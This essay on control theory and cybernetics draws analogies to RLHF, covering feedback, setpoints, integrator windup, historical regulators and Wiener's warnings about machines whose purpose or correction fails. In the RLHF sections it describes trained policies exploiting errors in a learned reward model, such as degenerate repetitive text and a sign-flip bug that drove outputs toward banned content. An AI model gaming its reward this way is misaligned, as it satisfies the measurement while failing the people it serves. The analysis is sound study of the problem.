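# Open-loop drift, integrator windup and setpoints: what control theory and cybernetics teach about AI objectives

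## Control loops and learned reward functions

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a system behave as its designer wants, even when the designer knows the system imperfectly and its surroundings keep disturbing it. Its central idea is feedback, which means measuring what the system does, comparing the measurement with the desired value, and acting on the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots all work this way. Cybernetics, a movement that began in the 1940s, applied the same idea to animals and societies as well as machines.

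AI developers now face a related problem. They want a model to write good summaries or helpful answers, but nobody can write a formula for "good" or "helpful". So they train a second network, called a learned reward function, to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train the model to score well on it. The reward function only approximates what people want, and long training may lead the model to produce outputs where the approximation fails.

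In control theory, small errors build up when nothing corrects them (drift), a regulator holds a chosen value (the setpoint), and a regulator that adds up its past errors can overshoot (integrator windup). The same equations may apply to training on learned rewards, or the analogy may be loose and experiments may contradict it.

### A heated room

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with a house, a gas furnace and a thermostat. The house is the *plant*, the thing the engineer wants to control (the chapter includes the furnace in the plant). The thermostat's thermometer is the *sensor*, and the furnace is the *actuator*, the device that can change the temperature. The householder chooses a *setpoint*, and the *error signal* is the setpoint minus the thermometer's reading. Cold weather, wind and open doors are *disturbances*, which change the temperature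 regardless of the setpoint. In the chapter's example, the outdoor temperature is 50°F and the setpoint rises from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace turns on, runs until the room is slightly too warm, shuts off, and turns on again when the room is slightly too cool, so the temperature keeps cycling around 65°F.

In about 1620 Cornelis Drebbel designed an incubator for hens' eggs that used an early control loop. A vessel of alcohol and mercury sat in the warm water around the egg box. As the water heated up, the alcohol expanded and pushed up a rod, which lowered a damper over the flue and choked the fire. The length of the rod determined the setpoint.

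Without the thermometer, the same heater could run on a fixed schedule. This is *open-loop control*, which means the commands do not depend on any measurement of the result. Suppose each kilowatt of heat holds the room 5°F above the outdoor temperature. That ratio of output to input is the plant's *gain*. To reach 65°F when it is 50°F outside, the heater must be scheduled to supply 3 kilowatts, and it will keep supplying 3 kilowatts even if conditions change. If the outdoor temperature falls to 39°F, the room falls by the same 11 degrees, to 54°F. If instead someone leaves a window ajar and the gain drops from 5 to 4, the room settles at 62°F.

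In *closed-loop control*, or feedback control, measurements of the result correct the commands. Put the thermometer back, and let the controller supply 2 kilowatts for every degree of error. (A real thermostat only switches on and off; a valve that opens by degrees makes the arithmetic simpler.) Then

room = outdoor + 5 × 2 × (65 − room), so room = (outdoor + 650) / 11.

At 50°F outdoors the room settles at 63.6°F, and at 39°F it settles at 62.6°F, so an 11-degree fall outside now lowers the room temperature by only one degree. The open window lowers it by about a third of a degree, compared with three degrees before. The loop gain is the product of the controller's gain and the plant's gain, here 10, and it determines how strongly the loop suppresses disturbances. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* does the same calculation for a car's cruise control with a loop gain of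 100, and finds that feedback makes the speed 101 times less sensitive to hills.

Whoever writes the schedule must know in advance how the heater affects the room and what the weather will be, and any mistake about either causes an error in the temperature. The feedback controller doesn't need exact knowledge of either. It needs a sensor, a heater that pushes the temperature in the right direction, and enough power for the coldest day, since an actuator at its limit (*saturation*) cannot respond to a larger command.

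Feedback also has drawbacks. The room in the example never reaches 65°F, because with no error the controller would supply no heat. A higher gain would shrink this error, but real loops contain delays, and too much gain can make them unstable, as when a public-address system squeals. Integral action, which responds to the accumulated error, removes the remaining error. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter on feedback, adds that the loop carries the sensor's noise into the system.

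A sensor can also be consistently wrong. A thermostat next to a fireplace can keep its own corner at 68°F while someone in another room shivers. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer's reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The chapter uses the story to show that automatic control is sometimes better than manual control. But an automatic controller also relies on the reading, because it has no other access to the batch's temperature.

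### Training on human judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy* because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used a four-part procedure to apply RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

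People first compare outputs. Ziegler and colleagues showed paid labellers the start of a text with four possible continuations, and the labellers picked the best. In an earlier version, labellers gave scores from 1 to 10, but these tended to drift during training as labellers grew used to the changing policy. Comparisons are noisy too. When Ziegler and colleagues answered the same questions themselves, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

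The researchers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each output a score, to these choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual formula for pairs, the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting means adjusting the network so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

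In the third part, the policy trains to raise its score from the reward model. The reward model is useful here because it can score more outputs than people could read. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels per task, but their policies trained on two million outputs.

Finally, a penalty limits how far the policy may move from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before this stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out of a sentiment task, one prompt about love produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With the policy written as π, the reference as ρ, a prompt as x and an output as y, training maximises

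E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ),

the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The number β is the price of moving away from the reference.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, and average these logarithms using the policy's probabilities as weights:

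KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / ρ(y)).

Suppose only two answers exist, A and B, and the reference gives each 50%. A trained policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A policy that still answered 50/50 would have a divergence of zero, and one that always answered A would have 0.693. The order matters, because swapping the trained policy and the reference in the formula gives 0.511.

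The same two answers show how the penalty works. Zeng and colleagues give a closed-form solution to the objective, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If A scores 1, B scores 0 and β is 0.455, the odds of A become e^(1/0.455), or about 9 to 1, which is the 90/10 policy. Its reward of 0.9 minus a penalty of 0.168 is 0.732. Always answering A would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.315, leaving 0.685. Halving β raises the best odds to about 81 to 1.

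### The inner loop and the outer loop

Control engineers who write about RLHF usually describe it as feedback. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the plant and the reward model as the source of the feedback signal, and states that this effectively closes the loop between the model's output and human intent. *When control meets large language models* (2026) likewise reports that recent surveys treat human preferences as a closed-loop signal.

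Whether the loop reaches human intent depends on whether developers keep updating the reward model during training. The *inner loop* runs from the policy's outputs to the reward model's scores and back to the policy's weights. It is closed because each weight update depends on a score of what the policy just produced. The *outer loop* runs from the policy's outputs to people, whose new judgments correct the reward model. If developers freeze the reward model, the inner loop keeps running but the outer loop is open, because nothing measures whether people still prefer the outputs that score higher. The same thing happens in the heated room if someone calibrates the thermometer once and never checks it again.

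The calibration can be expected to slip because the reward model learns from human comparisons of an earlier policy's outputs. As training changes the policy, the reward model must score text unlike its training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this shift as predictable whenever the evaluator stays fixed. The KL penalty slows the shift, but it compares the policy only with the reference policy. It uses no human judgment, so it cannot close the outer loop.

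Ziegler and colleagues ran the outer loop both open and closed. In their "offline" runs, labellers compared only the original model's outputs. In their "online" runs, labellers kept judging the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. The difference was negligible for continuing a story in a given style. For summaries, labellers preferred the online policy's output in about two-thirds of comparisons, though the researchers warned that results varied considerably between training runs. The online system was also hard to build, and lapses in the labellers' work often went unnoticed until training had ended. For future work, the researchers recommended collecting comparisons in batches. After each batch, they would fit the reward model and train the policy with the reward model frozen before collecting more comparisons, so the outer loop would close only between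 batches.

In an accident in the same project, a closed inner loop ran with nobody watching the result. A bug introduced by a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy trained towards the lowest-rated text while staying close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which would have let any labeller stop the training.

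### Regulating and maximising

The thermostat also differs from the policy in that it regulates, holding the temperature reading near a setpoint. When the reading rises above the setpoint, the error changes sign and the furnace shuts off, so a reading can be too high as well as too low. If the objective were instead to make the reading as high as possible, there would be no setpoint and no error signal. The furnace would run at full power, and moving the thermometer next to the flame would count as an improvement because it raises the reading.

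RLHF in its basic form maximises reward, with no score at which the policy is good enough. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, note that the training corrects a finished output "with no reference beyond the reward itself". The scores do not provide a setpoint either, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between them. Adding 100 to every score would change none of its predictions. A developer who wanted the policy to stop at a certain score would have to decide what that score meant.

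The KL penalty does bring the policy to rest, as it did at 90/10 in the example, but only because moving further would add more penalty than reward. The resting point depends on the penalty coefficient β and on the gap between the reward model's scores for the answers. If the reward model scored A 2 points above B when the correct gap was 1, the best policy at the same β would give A nearly 99%. By comparison, a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low leaves a well-regulated room about 2 degrees too warm.

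A single training run can hold one quantity near a setpoint while maximizing another. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty coefficient β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. They still maximized the learned reward, which had no setpoint.

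## How regulators hold a setpoint, and how they wind up, 1868 to the 1990s

Like the proportional controller in the heated room, the governors on steam engines always left a small error. In a centrifugal governor, the engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing outwards as the speed rises and partly close the steam valve. The arms must stay further out to keep the valve further closed, and that takes a higher speed. An engine that loses part of its load therefore settles slightly above its old speed.

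England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to the lecture notes *Feedback Control*. That year, physicist James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* gave the first mathematical theory of how they behave.

### Maxwell's moderators and governors

Maxwell used the name *moderator* for a regulator that simply adds resistance as the speed rises. Let V be the normal speed (the setpoint), v the actual speed, P the driving power, R the resistance, M the machine's moment of inertia and F the strength of the regulator. Then

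M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V).

At a steady speed the left side is zero, so

v = V + (P − R)/F.

Any surplus of driving power over resistance leaves a permanent error in speed. Doubling F, the correction applied per unit of error, halves the error, but no finite F removes it. James Watt's steam-engine governor is therefore only a moderator, meaning that it reduces the error but cannot remove it.

Maxwell reserved the name *governor* for a machine in which excess speed sets a separate mechanism moving. The mechanism keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high, and reverses when the speed is too low. It can come to rest only at the normal speed, V, so it brings the engine back to V after any change in load "within the working limits of the machine". This is integral action, because the resistance depends on the accumulated past error. The resistance can therefore stay high after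 the error has gone.

A governor of this kind can also make the speed oscillate. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built one with adjustable regulating power. Increasing that power made the regulation faster, until the governor began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. To find when this happens, Maxwell wrote small disturbances as a sum of terms of the form e^(nt), where each n is a root of a polynomial. A real root gives steady growth or decay, and a pair of complex roots gives an oscillation that grows or dies away. The machine is stable only if every root has a negative real part.

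For Jenkin's governor the polynomial is a cubic, and the condition is

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B.

Here B is the inertia of the moving mechanism, Y is the viscous drag on it, and G is the resistance it applies to the machine for each unit it moves, so G measures the strength of the integral action. If F/M and Y/B are both 1, the governor is stable as long as G/B stays below 2. Halving the drag lowers that limit to 0.75. Maxwell advised hanging a weight from the mechanism in a viscous liquid. For a compound governor with a fifth-degree polynomial, he found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were sufficient. Edward Routh in 1876 and Adolf Hurwitz in 1895 independently found the general criterion.

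### Steering through a steady wind

A ship's heading raises the same problem. Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian-born engineer working in the United States, analysed automatic steering in a 1922 paper that Bennett (1984), in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*, ranks with the work of Maxwell, Routh and Hurwitz. If α is the ship's deviation from its course and ρ the angle of the rudder, then

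Aα″ + Bα′ + kρ = D,

where the primes mark rates of change, A is the ship's inertia, B its resistance to turning, k the effectiveness of the rudder and D the turning force of the wind.

Suppose the steering gear sets the rudder angle in proportion to the deviation, ρ = mα. Once the ship has stopped turning, kmα = D, so the ship sails off course by D/(km) for as long as the wind blows. Terms that respond to the ship's rate of turn damp its swings, but they are zero once the turning stops, so this error remains. Minorsky called such devices "unpractical for this reason".

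Minorsky's alternative was to let the deviation control how fast the rudder moves:

dρ/dt = mα + nα′ + pα″.

The rudder now keeps turning until the deviation is gone, and then stays at whatever angle balances the wind. The same result follows from taking the rate of change of every term in the ship's equation. This replaces D with its own rate of change, which is zero in a steady wind, so the wind drops out and the ship returns to its course whatever the wind's strength. Good helmsmen already did this by feel when they held some "weather helm" against a steady push.

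Adding up dρ/dt over time gives a rudder angle with three parts. One is proportional to the deviation, one to its accumulated sum (its integral) and one to its rate of change (its derivative). Engineers now call this PID control, after those three words. Minorsky's stability condition puts a ceiling on the integral part:

(B + kp) × n > A × m.

A larger m cancels the wind's effect sooner, but if m exceeds a certain limit, the ship swings from side to side ever more widely. The limit is lower for a ship with more inertia.

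The US Navy let Minorsky test automatic steering on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923, but the trials are not evidence for integral action. Minorsky later wrote that they had controlled the rudder's speed, but Bennett checked the published circuits and found that they had controlled its angle. With terms for deviation and rate of turn, the ship kept yawing by about 2 degrees either way. Adding a term for angular acceleration cut the rudder's movements to no more than 2 or 3 degrees. The Navy then removed the equipment, mainly because the crews who would have used it strongly opposed automatic steering. Integral action reached industry by another route. In 1939, the Taylor and Foxboro instrument companies both sold pneumatic controllers that offered it under the name "reset" (Bennett, 1993, *Development of the PID Controller*).

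### One plant, with numbers

A small example makes the effect of integral action easy to calculate. Let the plant be

dy/dt = −y + u,

where u is the heater's output, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power), and y is the temperature above the surroundings, on a scale where full power eventually gives 1. With u constant, y moves towards u and covers about 63% of the remaining distance each second. Holding y at 0.5 takes an output of 0.5.

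Proportional control with a gain of 1 and a setpoint of 0.5 gives u = 0.5 − y. At rest y equals u, so y = 0.5 − y, and the temperature settles at 0.25, half what the householder asked for. A gain of 9 would raise it to 0.45. *PID Control*, a textbook chapter, simulates a slower plant made of three such stages in a row. Raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the steady error from 50% to about 17% but makes the output oscillate more. That plant becomes unstable at gains above 8, according to a cubic condition like Maxwell's.

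An operator can also remove the error by hand. Adding a fixed bias of 0.5 to the command gives u = (0.5 − y) + 0.5, and y settles at 0.5 exactly. But if someone opens a window that takes away 0.1 of the heat, the temperature drops to 0.45, and the operator has to reset the bias. Integral action resets it automatically, which explains the trade name. Write e for the error signal and I for the adjustable bias:

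u = e + I, dI/dt = e.

If the room starts cold, with y and I both at zero, the first command is 0.5. As the temperature y rises, the error e shrinks, but I grows by the same amount, so the command stays at 0.5 and y reaches 0.475 after three seconds. In the end e is 0 and I is 0.5. If the window opens, I climbs to 0.6 and y returns to 0.5.

*PID Control* gives a short proof that this works in general. Suppose the loop has come to rest with a constant nonzero error e₀. Then I grows by e₀ every second, so the command changes and the loop is not at rest. The resting error must therefore be zero. The proof assumes that the loop does come to rest, which Maxwell's and Minorsky's conditions have to guarantee, and that the actuator can carry out any command it receives.

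In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more general result, the *internal model principle*. If a controller must bring the error to exactly zero despite some class of disturbances, even when the plant's properties shift a little, it must contain a model of the process that generates those disturbances. The same holds for changing setpoints. An integrator with zero input produces a constant output, so a constant disturbance requires one integrator. A steadily rising setpoint requires two. The example has only one, so the temperature follows a setpoint rising by 0.1 per second but stays 0.1 behind it. A vibration at a fixed frequency requires an oscillator of that frequency. The fixed bias of 0.5 contained no model of the disturbance, so it worked only until the window opened.

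### Black's amplifier and the feedback path

Integral action brings the *measured* error to zero. Whether the true error is also zero depends on the measurement, and Harold Black's work on telephone amplifiers describes that dependence mathematically. Black, a Bell System engineer, invented the negative feedback amplifier in 1927, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*. Long-distance calls passed through many amplifiers in a row, and small changes in battery voltage at each one added up to serious changes along the line.

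Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, describes the remedy. The designer builds an amplifier with far more gain than the line needs and returns part of its output to the input so as to cancel the excess. If the amplifier multiplies a signal by μ and the feedback circuit multiplies the returned part by β, then

gain with feedback = μ / (1 − μβ).

When μβ is large, the overall gain is very nearly −1/β and barely depends on μ. Suppose μ = 10,000 and β = −0.01, where the minus sign means that the returned signal opposes the input. The overall gain is then 10,000/101, or 99.0. If ageing tubes cut μ by half, the gain falls to 98.0, a drop of about 1%. If a fault in the feedback circuit changes β by a tenth, to −0.011, the gain falls to 90.1, a drop of about 9%. The loop therefore corrects most of the fault in the amplifier but very little of the fault in the feedback circuit.

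Black found that raising the tubes' supply from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 for a conventional amplifier of similar size. In a field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, seventy of the amplifiers ran in a chain, and Black called the results "highly satisfactory". The design works because the feedback circuit is a simple passive network, which engineers can make much steadier than a vacuum tube.

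In a regulator, the sensor sits in the feedback path. *PID Control* derives a formula for the value at which the plant settles under proportional control when the sensor reads too high by n. In that formula, n appears only in "setpoint minus n", so a sensor that reads 0.1 too high has the same effect as a setpoint that is 0.1 too low.

If the thermometer in the example reads 0.1 too low, the proportional controller settles at 0.30 instead of 0.25, so half of the sensor's error reaches the plant. With integral action, the temperature settles at 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the full error reaches the plant. Better regulation makes the plant follow its sensor more closely, including the sensor's errors. The error signal doesn't reveal the fault, because it is zero when the temperature is wrong, so finding the fault takes a second thermometer.

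### Integrator windup

A saturated actuator stays at its limit whatever the plant does, so the loop is effectively open. If the controller keeps integrating the error during that time, the integral can become very large, and the error must then have the opposite sign for a long time before control returns to normal. Engineers call this growth *integrator windup*.

Return to the example, with the temperature resting at 0.5 and I also at 0.5. Someone now sets the setpoint to 2, which the plant cannot reach, because full power gives a temperature of only 1. The heater goes to full power and stays there. With t in seconds,

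y = 1 − 0.5e^(−t), so e = 2 − y = 1 + 0.5e^(−t).

The error never falls below 1. After ten seconds the integral is its starting value plus the accumulated error:

I = 0.5 + 10 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−10)) ≈ 11.

The setpoint then goes back to 0.5. The temperature is 1, so the error is −0.5 and the heater ought to turn down at once. But the command is −0.5 + 11 = 10.5, more than ten times what the heater can deliver, so it stays at full power and the temperature stays at 1. The integral falls by only 0.5 each second. The heater begins to turn down when the command reaches 1, which happens when I has fallen to 1.5:

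(11 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 19 seconds.

The temperature then takes another five seconds to fall to 0.52. Without windup, the same loop would make the whole correction in about three seconds.

The temperature overshoots because the integral has to fall from 11 to 0.5, and only a negative error can lower it. On a graph of temperature against time, the area above the setpoint must exceed any area below it by 10.5, whatever path the temperature takes. Each extra second spent at the impossible setpoint adds 1 to the integral and so two seconds to the delay. A smaller correction takes longer to begin because the negative error is smaller. If the new setpoint were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the error would be −0.1, and the heater would stay at full power for 99 seconds.

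Some plants respond more violently. *PID Control* simulates one that itself accumulates its input, as a tank accumulates water. After a large change of setpoint, the actuator is still at full power when the output reaches its target, because the integral peaks at that moment. The output overshoots far past the target, and the actuator swings between its limits several times before the loop settles.

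Windup occurs only when a controller accumulates error, the effect of that accumulated error is limited, and the controller keeps accumulating after that limit is reached. In the same example, a purely proportional controller would shut the heater off as soon as the setpoint returned to 0.5, because it stores no past error. With unlimited heater power, the temperature would have reached 2. Some early industrial controllers had both an integrator and a limit but did not wind up, because a motor turned the valve directly and the valve's position was itself the accumulated error. When the valve reached its stop, the accumulation stopped too.

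An integrator can wind up even when no actuator is at its physical limit. In a *cascade*, one controller supplies the setpoint for another. If an operator switches the lower controller to manual, the upper one no longer affects the plant, and its integral can wind up. The same can happen when several controllers share one actuator and a selector decides which of them has control. Windup can also occur outside PID controllers, for example in a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that adds up past error by rising for as long as a constraint is violated.

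### Stopping or draining the integral

Makers of analogue controllers knew about windup and invented several remedies, which they often kept as trade secrets. Engineers rediscovered the problem when they began to write controllers as computer programs. One precaution is to forbid setpoints that the plant cannot reach, but this tends to restrict the controller more than necessary and does not help when a disturbance causes the saturation.

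*Conditional integration*, also called clamping, stops the accumulation under stated conditions. The simplest rule is to freeze the integral whenever the actuator is at its limit, but this can lock the controller in place. Suppose the integral is already at 3 when the temperature is 1 and the setpoint 0.5. The command is 2.5, so the heater is at full power and the rule freezes the integral. The command then never changes. A better rule freezes the integral only when further accumulation would push the command deeper into saturation. If v is the command before the limit applies, the rule for the example is

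dI/dt = 0 if v > 1 and e > 0, or if v < 0 and e < 0;
dI/dt = e otherwise.

*Back-calculation* lets the integral go on changing but drains it in proportion to the gap between the command v and the actual output u:

dI/dt = e + (u − v)/T.

When the actuator is within its limits, u equals v and the extra term is zero. During saturation, the term forms a small feedback loop around the integrator, which pulls the command back towards the limit at a speed set by the tracking time T. Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, describe back-calculation as one of the earliest anti-windup methods and credit it to a 1967 paper by Fertik and Ross. A 1971 patent by Charles W. Ross of the instrument maker Leeds & Northrup, *Process Servo Control System Including Error Signal Limitation to Prevent Degraded Response*, describes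 a similar extra loop that is inactive until the controller's output passes a threshold. By the end of the 1980s there were enough such schemes that Åström and Rundqwist (1989), in *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It*, proposed a general procedure to unify them.

Now rerun the example using back-calculation with T = 1. During the ten seconds at full power, u is 1 and v is e + I, so

dI/dt = e + 1 − (e + I) = 1 − I.

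The error cancels, and the integral rises from 0.5 towards 1 instead of climbing to 11. When the setpoint returns to 0.5, the command is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which the heater can carry out immediately. The temperature falls smoothly and reaches 0.525 after three seconds.

Conditional integration holds the integral at 0.5 throughout, so the command drops to zero when the setpoint returns. The temperature reaches 0.5 after one second, dips to 0.43 and comes back. The table compares the two methods with the original controller.

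| After the setpoint returns to 0.5 | No anti-windup | Conditional integration | Back-calculation, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral at that moment | 11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Further time at full power | 19 s | none | none |
| Temperature after 1 s | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Temperature after 2 s | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Temperature after 5 s | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Temperature after 24 s | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

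With T = 10, the integral drains so slowly that it still reaches about 6.7, and the heater stays at full power for another seven seconds. A very small T drains it quickly, but if the controller has a derivative part, a brief false reading can then saturate the output and reset the integral by accident. *PID Control* recommends a value between the controller's derivative and integral time constants.

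Back-calculation also needs the true value of u, from a sensor on the actuator or from a model of its limits. If the limits in the model are wider than the real ones, some windup remains. If they are narrower, the controller leaves some of the available power unused. No anti-windup method extends the actuator's range, so during the ten seconds at a setpoint of 2, the temperature levelled off at 1 under all three controllers.

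### Saturation in the Gripen fighter

On 8 August 1993 a new JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed during a display over central Stockholm. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official investigation, describes the last seconds. The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h and briefly pushed the stick fully to the right to level the wings, then applied the opposite command, but the aircraft still rolled about 20 degrees too far. While correcting this, the pilot met an unexpected upward pitch and pushed the stick forward, and the aircraft began to swing in both roll and pitch. After two swings the nose pitched up sharply at low speed, and the pilot ejected unhurt. The aircraft fell on the island of Långholmen. About fifteen people reported injuries, and one woman spent some three weeks in hospital with burns. The same pilot had survived the crash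 of a Gripen prototype in 1989, and the investigators attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the flight control system.

Aircraft actuators are limited in speed as well as position. According to the aviation news service FlightGlobal, extreme stick movements could saturate the Gripen's computers. This saturation and the limited speed of the control surfaces delayed the aircraft's response and led to *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and reinforce the swing they are meant to stop.

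Such a delay occurs because the surface can move only so fast. Suppose its limit is 50 degrees per second, and the pilot orders 20 degrees one way and, 0.2 seconds later, 20 degrees the other way. By then the surface has moved 10 degrees in the original direction, and it needs another 0.2 seconds to return to neutral. During that time it keeps pushing the aircraft the wrong way. This resembles windup, because a past command continues to act after the pilot has reversed it, but the delay would occur even in a controller with no integral term.

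*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) reports that the flight control system of a modern unstable fighter typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees, so an extra lag of one eighth of a cycle is enough to make the loop unstable. A saturated rate limiter can add much of that lag.

Saturation is more dangerous in such an aircraft than in a heated room because the plant is unstable. In a lecture first given in 1989, Stein (2003) used the earlier Gripen crash to illustrate that feedback can make an unstable plant only *locally* stable. Changing one sign in the worked example shows why. Let dy/dt = y + u, with u between −1 and 1, so that y moves away from zero when u = 0. At y = 0.9, full correction (u = −1) makes dy/dt = −0.1 and y falls back toward zero, but at y = 1.1 it makes dy/dt = +0.1 and y keeps growing. No controller,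 however well tuned, can bring y back once it exceeds 1.

Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer, changed the software. FlightGlobal reported that the new version had eleven filters for pitch, roll and yaw, which limited the stick commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed. The filters removed the delay when the pilot made a rapid change.

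## Cybernetics on purpose, regulation and machines that cannot be corrected, 1943 to 1970

The Gripen's pilot kept correcting the aircraft, but the corrections took effect too late. An anti-aircraft gunner in the Second World War could make no correction at all once the shell had left the gun. If a shell takes 20 seconds to reach an aircraft flying at 120 metres per second, the aircraft moves 2.4 kilometres, so the gunner has to aim at where it will be. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict that position from tracking data. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

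### Purpose as feedback from a goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs alone. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. A clock is not, even though its maker had a purpose, because it runs in an orderly way but towards no final condition.

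They reserved the word *teleological* for purposeful behaviour that depends on the difference between the object's present state and the goal, which is the error signal described in earlier sections. Teleology had a bad reputation because philosophers had taken it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. The new definition does not require this, since the torpedo steers by signals that have already reached it.

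They argued that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, but not necessarily throughout. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from eye to brain to muscle in time to change the movement. The strike is therefore open-loop, like the shell's flight. Continuous feedback is more effective, especially when the goal moves. Prediction also helps, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone, and a gunner faces the same kind of problem.

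Feedback can also defeat the purpose it serves. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots, receives a stronger signal in the opposite direction, and overshoots again by more. Jenkin's governor had the same fault. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the light-seeking machine with patients who have a diseased cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient's hand shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but it swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, though their only evidence was the resemblance.

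The definition fits a regulator better than a maximiser, which has no final state to reach. It also doesn't specify whose goal the object pursues, so a torpedo that homes in on the ship that fired it counts as just as purposeful as one that hits the enemy.

### Wiener's warning

By the end of the 1950s the question had become practical. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 in 1961. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and revised the weights based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

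Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the checkers program to dispute the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener wrote that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. By then, criticism would be too late to prevent any damage. A learning program makes this problem worse, because its designer no longer follows many of the steps it takes to reach its conclusions.

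An off switch does not solve the problem, because human action is a feedback process and needs information. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot feel where their limbs are, and so cannot stand. The supervisor of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch but not know when to use it.

Wiener then gave two examples of instructions that are carried out with results nobody wanted. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they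 must first be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

The argument combines two faults, a wrong objective and a missing or slow correction loop. Wiener's cases contain them in different proportions.

| Case | Objective | Obstacle to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Driver heading for a wall | Correct | The driver reacts too slowly |
| Patient with ataxia | Correct | No sensation of the body's position |
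| Sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water | Incomplete, because the order sets no limit | The boy has forgotten the spell that stops it |
| Bottle factory | Wrong, because it ignores sales | The owner learns of the surplus six months late |
| Monkey's paw | Incomplete, because it omits the son's safety | The wish takes effect in one irreversible step |

In the bottle factory, the two faults multiply:

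surplus = (daily production − daily sales) × days until correction.

Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day more than it can sell. An owner who checks every week finds 70,000 surplus bottles, and one who checks after 180 days finds 1.8 million. If faster machinery makes the daily surplus ten times larger, the owner must check ten times as often to keep the surplus at each check the same. A surplus builds up only when the objective is wrong and the correction is delayed, and it grows until the owner makes the correction.

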